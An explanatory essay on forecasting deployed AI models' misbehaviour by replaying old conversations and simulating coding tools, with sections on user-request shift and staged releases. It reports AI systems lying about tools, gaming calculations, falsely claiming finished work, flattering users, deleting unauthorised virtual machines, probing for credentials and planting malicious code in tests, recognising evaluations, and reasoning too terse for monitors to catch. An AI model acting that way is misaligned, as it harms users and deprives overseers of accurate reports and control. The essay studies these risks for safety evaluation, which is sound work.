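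However, this correction isn't reliable. Across the nine categories for which the paper gives the figures, it improves four forecasts, worsens four and leaves one unchanged, and it reduces the average error only from a factor of about 1.5 to 1.4. The environment evidently doesn't distort every model's behaviour equally. Predictions of direction may have held up better than predictions of the rates themselves because they compare two simulated rates, which cancels any distortion the two share.

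### How old the prefixes should be

The GPT-5.2 prefixes came from conversations between 11 December and 31 January, but the researchers scored the forecasts on conversations from 12 to 26 March. Even the newest prefix was almost six weeks older than the first conversation scored. The researchers chose a long window for the prefixes because it covers more kinds of conversation and is less affected by seasonal swings, such as students asking for help before exams.

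Later analysis made them doubt this choice. They calculated each category's weekly rate for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and compared the variation within one model's deployment with the change from one model to the next. For the typical category, the variation within a deployment was larger, so the choice of week could matter more than which of two consecutive models was answering. The change between models was larger only for the categories that varied most.

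That suggests using the most recent prefixes available. But OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during each deployment, which may explain part of the weekly variation. Fresh prefixes wouldn't help with that part unless the replay also used the latest instructions. The evidence on weekly variation comes only from the three older models, because the GPT-5.4 data covered too short a period.

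Fresh prefixes seem to matter over longer periods. Forecasts made by replaying WildChat conversations, which date from 2023 and 2024, were less accurate but still informative.

### A small step in capability

The error from old prefixes was small, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a more capable model. A/B also reflects the season, the news, who was using ChatGPT and which earlier replies the conversations contained. The combined error was at most 2.5 times, which suggests that the gain in capability changed the inputs little in these categories, although some of the effects may have cancelled each other out.

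GPT-5.4 came out three months after GPT-5.2 and was only modestly more capable. OpenAI found that it performed about as well on most of the hard prompts. On HealthBench, a test of 5,000 realistic conversations about health, it scored 62.6% against GPT-5.2's 63.3%. It did improve in some areas, and was OpenAI's first general-purpose model to need the safeguards for high capability in cybersecurity. But people presumably use those abilities mostly through coding agents and developers' own applications, and the study excluded both. Everyday requests, such as for a recipe or a cover letter, would have been much the same in March as in January.

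Users also had little time to adapt. Scoring began a week after the release and ended two weeks later, when many people may not yet have discovered what the new model could do.

Williams and colleagues caution that their results don't establish how well the method would work if a model suddenly gained a new capability. In the spreadsheet example, if GPT-5.2 couldn't open a spreadsheet at all, its logs might contain hardly any requests to check one. The sum that gives the forecast would then leave out the conversations in which the new model misbehaves, even with a perfect replay environment.

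The study does give good evidence for a narrower claim, that most of what changed between these models was how they replied to familiar kinds of message. Some behaviours changed a lot, including a threefold rise in lying about tools, even though the old and new prefixes were similar enough to give similar rates. For a modest update to an existing chatbot, changes in replies may be the main thing to forecast.

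### Failures too rare for the sample

Even with the right distribution of prefixes, some failures are too rare to appear. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in a simulation of a million is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would occur about a hundred times in a service that handles a billion. A developer would need to simulate about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and might then have to recognise it from a single example. OpenAI says that its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and that it still relies on adversarial testing for rare and severe risks.

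Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and weighting the results to correct for this, as in the methods for finding rare failures from weaker versions of a model. This makes better use of a fixed budget, but it can't supply missing conversations. The simulation will miss both rare failures on familiar requests and common failures on unfamiliar ones, and more computing power will reveal only the rare failures on familiar requests.

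### Does the model recognise a replay?

A forecast could also fail because the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, and it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations. It gave the same label to 99% to 100% of transcripts from conventional tests, many of which have giveaways such as exam-style questions. The model's written reasoning mentioned being in an alignment evaluation in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones, but in 1.2% of one group of conventional alignment tests and 26.8% of another. Reasoning about oversight more generally, which the researchers call metagaming, appeared in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.076% of simulated ones, and between 0.8% and 76% of conventional tests.

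In this comparison, GPT-5.2 continued its own earlier conversations, but a candidate model continues conversations written by another model, and a capable one might notice that the earlier replies aren't in its own style. The averages also cover mostly harmless requests, so they provide little evidence about the few conversations in which a model would have a reason to behave differently when observed.

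What a model believes a test is about may affect its behaviour more than recognising that it is being tested. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' decisions in agent safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests, whereas models that behaved well only when watched would have done better. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose changed its performance substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. Low awareness in a simulation is therefore a good sign, but comparing simulated with real behaviour, as Williams and colleagues did with B and C, is a more direct check.

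### Before and after GPT-5.4

OpenAI had tried an earlier version of the method, which Williams, Raymond and Carroll described in December 2025 along with an early account of calculator hacking in GPT-5.1. According to OpenAI, that version could predict whether a behaviour was about to become far more common. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI uses the forecasts in the same limited way, to check for serious deterioration that would call for further investigation.

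Another way to learn about a model before its full release is to give it to some users early. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive in 1.6% of replies in large samples from such trials. A trial needs no replay environment, and the conversations contain the new model's own earlier replies, but real people are exposed to whatever goes wrong. These rates also depend a lot on how they are measured. Williams and colleagues used a slightly different list of behaviours and different graders, and their rates for GPT-5.2's deceptive behaviours add up to less than 1%.

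OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) published the next set of forecasts, this time from conversations with GPT-5.4. It put potential violations of the harassment policy at about 56 per 100,000 replies. It calls the method experimental and its estimates sometimes significantly biased, because GPT-5.4's simulated rates differed from its real ones on the same conversations. It also warns that removing personal details from the logs may cause false alarms about fabricated facts, perhaps more for one model than the other, since a model that answers a message with a name or date removed may appear to be making things up. If the same thing happened in the GPT-5.4 study, it would have affected one of the categories with the most influence on the overall score.

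By September, OpenAI was using simulations of its employees' coding work to compare models and forecast misaligned behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in more than 54,000 simulated tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Like the predictions of direction, this compares two models in the same simulated environment, so some of the environment's faults should cancel out. It doesn't establish how often Astra would misbehave in real use, or what it would do with tasks that employees had not yet thought to give Sol.

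## When the old logs are a poorer match: public chats and coding agents

The GPT-5.4 forecasts started from recent conversations in the product where the model was about to be deployed. OpenAI has also tried the replay method on logs that are a poorer match for the inputs a new model will receive. Public conversations from 2023 and 2024 are much older, and people use chatbots differently now. Recordings of coding sessions can be recent, but a coding agent's own actions determine much of what it reads next.

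### Replaying WildChat

WildChat holds a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the users agreed to the release of anonymised transcripts. Williams and colleagues picked 100,000 of these at random and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply. They graded the replies in the same categories as before and compared each category's rate with its rate in real ChatGPT use.

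The WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. Choosing the better of two models from the WildChat forecasts was right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The age of the conversations may not explain the whole gap. GPT-5.2's real rate for extremism was 0.8 per 100,000 replies, so even a representative sample of 100,000 replies would contain no example about 45% of the time. The private logs supplied about 200,000 conversations for each of the older models, which reduces this sampling noise.

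For OpenAI, a forecast that is off by a factor of 2.44 has little value, because assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue was more accurate. But outside auditors rarely know the old rates, and they usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's grader uses to judge misaligned conduct such as lying about tools. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the grader, the average WildChat error in those categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

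*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extends the comparison to five models by adding GPT-5 and o3, an earlier reasoning model, so its figures differ from the original paper's. It reports that forecasts of misaligned conduct were off by an average factor of 3.6 with the reasoning and 4.0 without it. Leaving out the reasoning hurt forecasts of concealed uncertainty most, presumably because a confident answer gives no sign of the doubts that came before it.

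They also checked whether WildChat reveals differences between models. For each category, they ranked the five models by their WildChat rates and again by their real rates. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The old conversations therefore give some information about how the models differ, but an auditor who ranked five models this way would often get part of the order wrong.

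### Old questions and new failures

The age of the data mattered most in six categories that Sheahan and Carroll link to agent-like work: misrepresenting completed work, promising background work, fabricating facts, lying about tools, concealing uncertainty and calculator hacking. Raw errors in these categories were about 37 times larger than in the others. A few extreme cases probably account for much of that difference, since 95% of all the forecasts were within a factor of about 11. But errors in the six categories were also significantly larger on a second measure, which allows for chance in small counts.

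Calculator hacking is unusual in this group because GPT-5.1 did it about as often on WildChat as in real use. No model did this when people wrote the WildChat messages, but a replay can still reveal it because the candidate model writes the replies that are graded. The behavior presumably requires only a question that involves some arithmetic, a browser tool and a model prone to it. People were asking such questions in 2023, and the replay supplied the tool and the model.

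Other failures occur only on inputs that are rare in the old data. A model can't falsely claim to have finished a long task unless someone gives it one, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, while 3% were only a greeting. If long tasks make up 5% of today's traffic but only 0.1% of WildChat, the forecast for false claims of completing them will be too low by a factor of 50, even if the model behaves identically in both settings. Reweighting would help little, because 100,000 WildChat conversations would include only about 100 long tasks.

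The real rates in this comparison came from ChatGPT, where far fewer conversations involve agent-like work than in Codex. Old chats would presumably be an even worse guide to a coding agent's inputs. Sheahan and Carroll call for public collections of long sessions that involve tool use, and for AI companies to check them against private data as they did with WildChat.

Researchers can also use public prompts to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, then used an OpenAI model to flag replies as misaligned. Anthropic researchers had already scored 11 of these models with Petri, a tool that generates artificial conversations to provoke serious misconduct. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs of these models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but don't know which is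 right. Ordinary chats may reveal a general tendency that also affects high-stakes behaviour, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect everyday faults such as making things up. If newer models do better on both tests, release dates could also explain much of the agreement.

### When the log can't supply the next input

A coding agent opens files, runs tests and sends requests to other services, and each result becomes part of its input. A session can involve hundreds of these tool calls. Suppose the log shows that GPT-5.4 ran a project's tests and two failed. If GPT-5.5 edits a file before running the tests, the log doesn't show which ones would fail. To replay the session with GPT-5.5, a developer needs to know how the environment would have responded to actions that GPT-5.4 didn't take.

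Restoring everything the tools depended on is often impractical. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would be dangerous, because it might leak data or delete something during a test meant to check for such behavior. So Williams and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5.4, write the tools' responses. Like ReQueST's simulator, it predicts what will follow an action, but the researchers gave it four aids so that it wouldn't have to rely on its training alone.

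- **The original session.** If the candidate makes a call that the old model also made, the simulator can return the recorded result, and it can adapt the results of similar calls. The recording also includes accidents such as a lost connection. These are worth reproducing, because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour.
- **The codebase from the time of the session.** The simulator has a copy of the project's files as they stood at that moment. It can run the candidate's commands on this copy and return the actual results, unless they need a network or some other outside system.
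- **A database of past calls.** The simulator can look up how a tool responded in other conversations, and so learn what its output usually looks like.
- **Read-only network services.** The simulator can look things up in the services that the candidate tries to use, but it can't change anything in them.

The researchers tested the simulator on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, all with a complete record of the code. A judge, also based on GPT-5.4, saw the start of a session followed by a real and a simulated continuation in random order, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all four. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge couldn't tell them apart. Each aid helped on its own, and combining them helped more.

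A simulated response can look realistic and still be wrong. A report that every test passed may be as believable as one that lists three failures, but only the second gives the candidate a failure to hide. Another weakness is that GPT-5.4 is both simulator and judge, so the judge may miss the simulator's typical mistakes. However, the researchers improved the instructions for both over eight alternating rounds, so the simulator was tested against a judge that was also improving.

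Comparing the candidate's behaviour in simulation with its behaviour in real use is a more direct test. According to OpenAI, when GPT-5.4 replayed its own past sessions using simulated tools, it misbehaved at rates "just about" within the error bars of its rates in real use. But a model replaying its own sessions will probably repeat many of its original tool calls, which makes the tools easier to simulate.

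### If the candidate takes a different path

Williams and colleagues note that the original session is less useful when the candidate does something substantially different from its predecessor. The copy of the codebase remains useful because the simulator can run the candidate's new code and get real test results, even if the candidate has rewritten half the program. The database shows what a response should look like, but not what a particular call would have returned.

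Read-only services can handle new queries, but they can't show the effects of the candidate's own changes. Suppose the candidate deletes a file from cloud storage and then lists the folder. The real folder still contains the file, so the simulator has to keep track of the deletion and leave the file out of the listing. If another program depends on the file, the simulator also has to predict what the deletion would break.

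The simulator is therefore least reliable for new actions that change outside systems, which are also some of the most dangerous. A more capable model may take more of these actions because it can get further into a task before getting stuck. Errors in the simulated responses can also add up over a long session, because each one may change what the candidate does next. Selecting sessions whose code OpenAI could fully restore may hide some of these problems, since those sessions may depend less on outside systems than the rest.

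### Forecasts for GPT-5.5 and later models

The GPT-5.5 system card describes how OpenAI used simulated tools to compare GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 on its employees' coding work. Some prefixes came from GPT-5.4 sessions and others from sessions with a nearly finished version of GPT-5.5. The second group reduces the mismatch in inputs because people made those requests when they already had most of the new model's abilities available. A company can collect such prefixes by letting its staff use a model early, but staff may not work the way customers do. OpenAI treats the results mainly as evidence about risks inside the company.

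In the simulation, GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories. It more often treated existing work as its own, ignored limits the user had set on code changes, and started work when the user had only asked a question. Nearly all of this misalignment was minor. A monitor rated the severity of each case from 0 to 4, and each model reached level 3 in 0.01% of cases and never level 4.

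The monitor may underrate kinds of misbehaviour it has no description of. To test this, OpenAI removed the descriptions of known categories from the monitor's instructions, one at a time. The monitor still rated 95% of the level 3 cases at 2 or above, but rated fewer than half of them at level 3. A low rate at level 3 is therefore better evidence about familiar kinds of misbehaviour than about new ones.

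OpenAI had also forecast GPT-5.5's behaviour in ChatGPT, but its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that the simulation had since changed too much to compare those forecasts fairly with the new measurements. For example, the harassment forecast fell from about 56 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.5 to 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the next flagship model, but a direct comparison of the two models in the new simulation found no significant difference. Most of the fall must therefore have come from changes in how OpenAI measured harassment.

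The best check of a coding forecast also concerns GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation predicted that it would reach level 3 more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI found increases of similar size when it monitored employees' use of the model. Level 3 covers conduct that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. In one real case, a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and deleted working files. OpenAI suspects that the model's greater persistence explains part of the increase. The check is encouraging, but some of the prefixes again came from a nearly finished version of the new model, so it doesn't show how accurate the forecast would have been with only the predecessor's sessions.

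The table compares the three coding simulations. OpenAI changed its severity ratings and categories between them, so the rates are comparable only within a row.

| New model | Old model | Judge picked the simulated session as real | Level 3 or above, old model | Level 3 or above, new model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | 47.5% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 | 42% | Lower | Higher |
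| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.6% | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The simulations of the two later models were easier to recognise as simulations than GPT-5.5's. They may have been less realistic, perhaps because the newer models strayed further from the recorded sessions. But GPT-5.6 Sol had also replaced GPT-5.4 as the judge, and a better judge would recognise more simulations even if they were just as realistic.

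### Fewer flags for GPT-6 Astra

The last row of the table is based on 34 flags for GPT-6 Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Flags generally fell, but Astra received more for searching for credentials than Sol did. The overall drop is large, but there are reasons to doubt that Astra's behaviour improved by as much.

Astra may have suspected that it was being tested. According to OpenAI, its reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. Several models had produced those sessions, so some of the gap may reflect differences between models rather than faults in the simulation. Even without the tasks in which either model showed such awareness, Astra had about 57% fewer flags than Sol. But this excludes only the tasks in which a model put its suspicion into words.

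OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning tends to be shorter than Sol's and to reveal less about misbehaviour. The monitor relies on that reasoning to judge the coding sessions, so some of the drop in flags may be due to the monitor missing more misbehaviour.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran into a similar problem with simulated tools, using invented scenarios instead of recorded sessions. It gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, Astra went beyond the challenge in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to slip malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out using the internet more explicitly, Astra went beyond the challenge in 2 of 500 runs.

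Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies. If it attacks only when it has correctly recognised a simulation, the tests overstate how often it would attack in real use. But a model may reason this way without having recognised a simulation. In earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted outside their instructions.

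## What people ask of a new model once it is released

Developers can simulate a tool's responses, but only people using a new model can supply the requests that its abilities prompt. Staged release lets developers collect these requests at limited risk. They first release a weaker version, or give the full model to a small group, and use what they learn to decide whether to continue the release. They learn more the more closely the weaker version resembles the full model, or the first users resemble later ones.

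### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI used a staged release for GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), lists the misuses OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse on social media, and spam and phishing. OpenAI released a version with 124 million parameters in February 2019, then versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November.

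Outside researchers could study the largest version of GPT-2 before the public had it. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people rated the credibility of text from the last three versions at 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. OpenAI treated the small final increase as a reason to release the largest version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed, for four ideologies, that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. These tests measured what the model could do for a hostile user, but not how many such users there would be.

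OpenAI looked for misuse of the versions of GPT-2 it had already released. By November, it had found no strong evidence of any. It had seen people discuss GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing, but had found no code, documentation or cases of misuse. This was only weak evidence that no misuse had occurred, because anyone could download the released versions and run them privately, where OpenAI had no logs. OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't be aware of every threat. It also expected misuse to become more likely as text generators became more reliable and coherent, so the lack of strong evidence of misuse over nine months with GPT-2 was a poor guide to later models.

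The useful applications were hard to predict too. OpenAI's announcement mentioned writing assistants, dialogue agents, translation and speech recognition, but not programming. By August, when OpenAI reviewed the first six months, a developer had built a code-completion tool on GPT-2. Programming has since become one of the main uses of language models. Anthropic (2026) reports in its Economic Index, a series of studies of how people use Claude, that computing and mathematical tasks account for 35% of conversations on Claude.ai.

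### How people misused GPT-3

GPT-3 ran on OpenAI's own servers, so the company could see much more of what people did with it. OpenAI began giving developers and researchers access through a private trial in June 2020. It had paid particular attention to influence operations, in which someone spreads misleading content to sway public opinion. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company stopped hundreds of people or groups trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI hadn't anticipated some of these uses, and others were more common than it had expected.

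Spam was already on the 2019 list, so at least part of the error was in judging how common each kind of misuse would be. That error affected the safeguards. OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's output because earlier influence operations had involved people writing long misleading texts, but a pilot study then showed that the limits had little effect on violations of its policies. OpenAI came to believe that short posts drawing attention to misleading content could be the greater risk.

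OpenAI gave no rates for each kind of misuse, so we can't calculate from its account how far off the forecast was. The surprise is more convincing because OpenAI found unexpected kinds of misuse even though its detection systems had at first looked mainly for the expected ones. Still, a skilled influence operation may be harder to detect than medical spam. The contrast with GPT-2 also doesn't establish that greater capability led to more misuse, because OpenAI had become much better placed to notice it.

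### How prompts change over time and between users

Most requests aren't attempts at misuse. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied ordinary prompts from WildChat. Their framework, LENS, divides the English conversations in three ways:

- by time, into 12 periods with equal numbers of prompts
- by user group, according to when people first appeared in the data and how many prompts they sent per day
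- by location, into nine cities, states or regions

They then paired prompts from one period, group or place with prompts from another. This gave 192 settings in which a model trained on the first set has to answer the second.

The paper's main measure of the shift between two sets of prompts is MAUVE. It converts each prompt into numbers that represent its meaning, groups similar prompts, and compares how common each group is in the two sets. A score near 1 means the sets are very similar, and a score near 0 means they have little in common. Random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96 against each other.

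To test whether the shift mattered, the researchers fine-tuned three small models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In each setting, they trained one copy on the first set of prompts and another on data that matched the test. They then used GPT-4o to judge which copy gave better answers to 100 test prompts.

| What changed | Settings | Average MAUVE score | Mismatched copy lost | Mismatched copy won |
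| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Location | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The 73% average loss in the paper's abstract is the share of comparisons that the mismatched copy lost, not a fall in quality. When the mismatch was in time, the two copies were fairly evenly matched, though the gap tended to widen with the delay between training and test. One model trained on the first four periods was tested on prompts from four periods later, and it lost 53% of comparisons and won 30%. The test may understate the effect of time, because the matched copy was trained on all the data up to and including the test period, so much of its data was also old.

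The result for user groups is harder to explain. These groups had the most similar prompts of the three kinds of setting, but the mismatched copy almost never won. Better training answers in some groups can't be the reason, because the researchers tested every pair of groups in both directions. A possible cause is that they kept the test prompts out of the matched training data, but apparently not other prompts by the same people. Heavy users often sent variations of one template, so the matched copy may have trained on near-copies of the test prompts. If so, the 87% figure overstates how much worse a model does when new people start using it.

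Seegmiller and Preum also read 30 pairs of prompts for each kind of change. Later prompts tended to be longer, with more explicit instructions about format. In one early prompt, a user asked for sentences containing the word "impartial", while in a later one, a user gave detailed rules for writing instructions for Midjourney, an image generator. People could make the later request only because another company had released Midjourney, so a chatbot's inputs can change even if the chatbot stays the same.

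### Requests across Claude releases

Anthropic has more recent data on the same services, collected as it released new models. Its March 2026 Economic Index report compares Claude.ai conversations from November 2025 and February 2026, before and after the release of Claude Opus 4.5.

| Share of Claude.ai conversations | November 2025 | February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten most common tasks | 24% | 19% |
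| Coursework | 19% | 12% |
| Personal use | 35% | 42% |

At this level of detail, almost all the tasks in the February sample had appeared in earlier ones, though their frequencies changed. The new model may not explain these changes. Students in some countries were on holiday in February. If coursework had fallen to 12% and the balance between work and personal use had stayed the same, personal use would have risen to about 38%. The other four percentage points need another explanation. Anthropic mentions an increase in sign-ups, which brought in more casual users, and a shift of coding work from the website to its other products.

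The prompts on Claude.ai also became slightly simpler, with the average education needed to understand one falling from 12.2 to 11.9 years. Seegmiller and Preum, by contrast, had found more elaborate prompts in the later WildChat data. The requests a service receives evidently don't always become more demanding as its models improve.

Requests changed more in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The share spent deploying, monitoring or otherwise operating software rose from 14% to 21%, and writing and data analysis together rose from about 10% to 20%. Fixing may have declined because better models leave fewer mistakes, but the data don't establish this.

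The tasks also became more ambitious. Anthropic estimated what each would cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average rose by 27%. A shift towards more expensive kinds of work can't explain the whole increase, because tasks of the same kind also became more valuable, by about 43% for building software and 32% for fixing it. A log from October would therefore contain examples of the main kinds of work people gave Claude in April, but its tasks would be smaller on average than April's.

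How long an agent works unattended is another measure of how much people ask of it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures turns in Claude Code, each of which runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between late September 2025 and early January 2026. Long turns give an agent the most opportunity to do something unexpected, and a developer who looked only at typical turns would have missed this change.

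The increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that capability wasn't the only cause, and suggests that people were also learning to trust the tool and giving it harder tasks. The smoothness is evidence against an immediate response to each release. But people may take months to discover what a new model can do, so a sudden gain in capability could also change requests gradually.

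### New uses, new users and new products

A service's average request can change because existing users ask for different things, new people arrive, or the product changes. The effects of these changes can also offset one another. Suppose 10% of an agent's sessions are long tasks. After a new model comes out, long tasks rise to 14% of existing users' sessions, but new users now account for half of all sessions, and only 4% of theirs are long tasks. The overall share falls to 9%, even though existing users are giving the agent long tasks more often.

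Something like this may have happened in Claude Code. Its user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests this was partly because the user base became larger and more varied, and partly because people returned from holiday to more tightly defined work. Overall figures can't separate the two effects.

Comparing long-time and new users at one moment reveals only a little about how experience changes what people ask for. Anthropic found that people who had signed up a year earlier used Claude for personal matters in 38% of conversations, compared with 44% for the newest users. Experience may explain the difference, but the two groups may also have differed from the start. Early adopters are more likely to be programmers, for example, and people who found Claude unhelpful may have left before the year was up.

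Following the same people over time avoids most of this problem. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that individual employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools. New arrivals can't explain a rise in one person's output, but a new model, a new feature or growing experience could. The study measures employees' output rather than their requests, and employees may not use the tools as customers do.

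A developer can isolate the effect of the product by comparing requests to the same model in two products. In its June 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) rated how much of the decision-making people left to Claude on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points higher than conversations in chat and Cowork (another Anthropic product). About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more within the same kinds of task. A blog post, for instance, took a median of 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork but a single prompt in Claude Code. Among sessions with Sonnet, one class of Claude models, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. So if a developer releases a new model together with a new interface, some of the change in requests will come from the interface. However, people choose which product to use, so part of the gap may reflect differences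 between the users.

What people ask also varies with the day of the week and the time of year. In the same report, personal use rose from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, a larger change than the one between November and February. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May.

None of these datasets separates all the causes. A developer could get closer by giving the new model to a random half of existing users and leaving everything else the same. The difference between the halves would measure how current users respond to the model, but not the effects of people who join because of the release or of habits that spread only once everyone has access.

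### When the model changes its own data

The theory of performative prediction deals with models that change the data they will later receive. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation app that sends so many drivers down the fastest route that the route becomes congested.

A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower error on the data that results from deploying it. A developer who keeps retraining on the latest data may eventually reach such a model, after which retraining changes nothing. A stable model may still have a higher error than the performatively optimal model, which has the lowest error when each model is measured on the data that its own deployment produces. Finding the optimal model generally requires knowing how people would respond to models that nobody has deployed.

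A simple example shows how retraining can settle. Suppose the difficulty of a request is a single number, and the average difficulty of people's requests is 10 plus half the model's level. The developer starts with a model at level 0 and sets each new model's level to the average difficulty of the requests in the latest log.

| Release | Model's level | Forecast from the previous log | Average request it receives |
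| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0 | None | 10 |
| Second | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Third | 15 | 15 | 17.5 |
| Fourth | 17.5 | 17.5 | 18.75 |
| Eventually | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The value in the first log is only half the final value. Each forecast is too low, but the error halves with each release, from 5 to 2.5 to 1.25. So the error can be small between two similar models, as it was when GPT-5.2's conversations were used to forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour, but could still be large over a bigger step. If the developer went straight from level 0 to level 20, the forecast would be 10 and the average request would be 20.

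Retraining settles here because requests respond weakly enough to the model's level. If the average request is 10 plus c times the model's level, each round multiplies the distance from the stable point by c. With c = 0.5, that distance halves each round. With c = 1.1, successive logs average 10, 21, 33.1 and grow without limit. Kehrenberg and colleagues state more generally that repeated retraining reaches a stable point if both the error function and the response of the data are sufficiently well behaved.

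The response can also be negative, for example when a better model makes fewer mistakes for users to complain about. With c = −0.5, the averages of successive logs are 10, 5, 7.5 and so on, approaching 6.7, so the first log overstates the final value.

With two logs, the developer can try to predict where the process will end. Requests rose from 10 to 15 when the level rose from 0 to 10, so c is 0.5 and the stable point is 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20. But anything else that affects the second log can change this prediction a lot. If exam season adds 2 to the log's average, c appears to be 0.7 and the predicted end point is 33. If users have made only half of their adjustment when the developer collects the log, the average is 12.5, c appears to be 0.25 and the predicted end point is 13.

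The basic theory leaves out this second complication because it assumes that people respond to each model at once and have no memory of earlier ones. If users take months to adjust, a developer who releases a new model every few months might never see how people use a model once they have fully adapted to it.

### What a limited trial can miss

A trial with real users can supply realistic requests and still fail to reveal a problem. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The company said that its standard tests had looked good and that the small number of users who tried the update in advance had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off,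 but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the update.

OpenAI's main mistake in this case was what it measured. People may enjoy flattery, so a larger trial of whether they liked the model could have produced the same reassuring result with more confidence. But the problem became more serious because, according to OpenAI, people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier. A model that agrees too readily can do more harm to someone thinking of leaving their family than to someone who wants help with a spreadsheet.

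The requests collected in a trial also depend on who takes part. On Claude.ai, the tasks with the most experienced users included AI research and fundraising for start-ups, while those with the newest users included writing haikus and checking sports scores. A trial limited to enthusiasts would probably make the average request look more demanding than it will be. It might also include few of the personal conversations in which sycophancy is most harmful.

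A short trial can mislead in the opposite direction, because people give an agent more freedom as they get used to it. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. The more experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions, which suggests that many were still watching. Some of the difference in freedom may again come from who stays with the product. But if experience explains even part of it, a trial of a few days will contain too few cases of an agent working alone.

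*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) acknowledges that a staged release may not reveal every use and proposes letting a neutral third party choose who gets early access. This could bring in a wider range of users, and it would make outside auditors less afraid of losing access if they publish unflattering results. But a group chosen for variety would not show how common each use will be, so a developer would still need a random sample or a way to weight the results.

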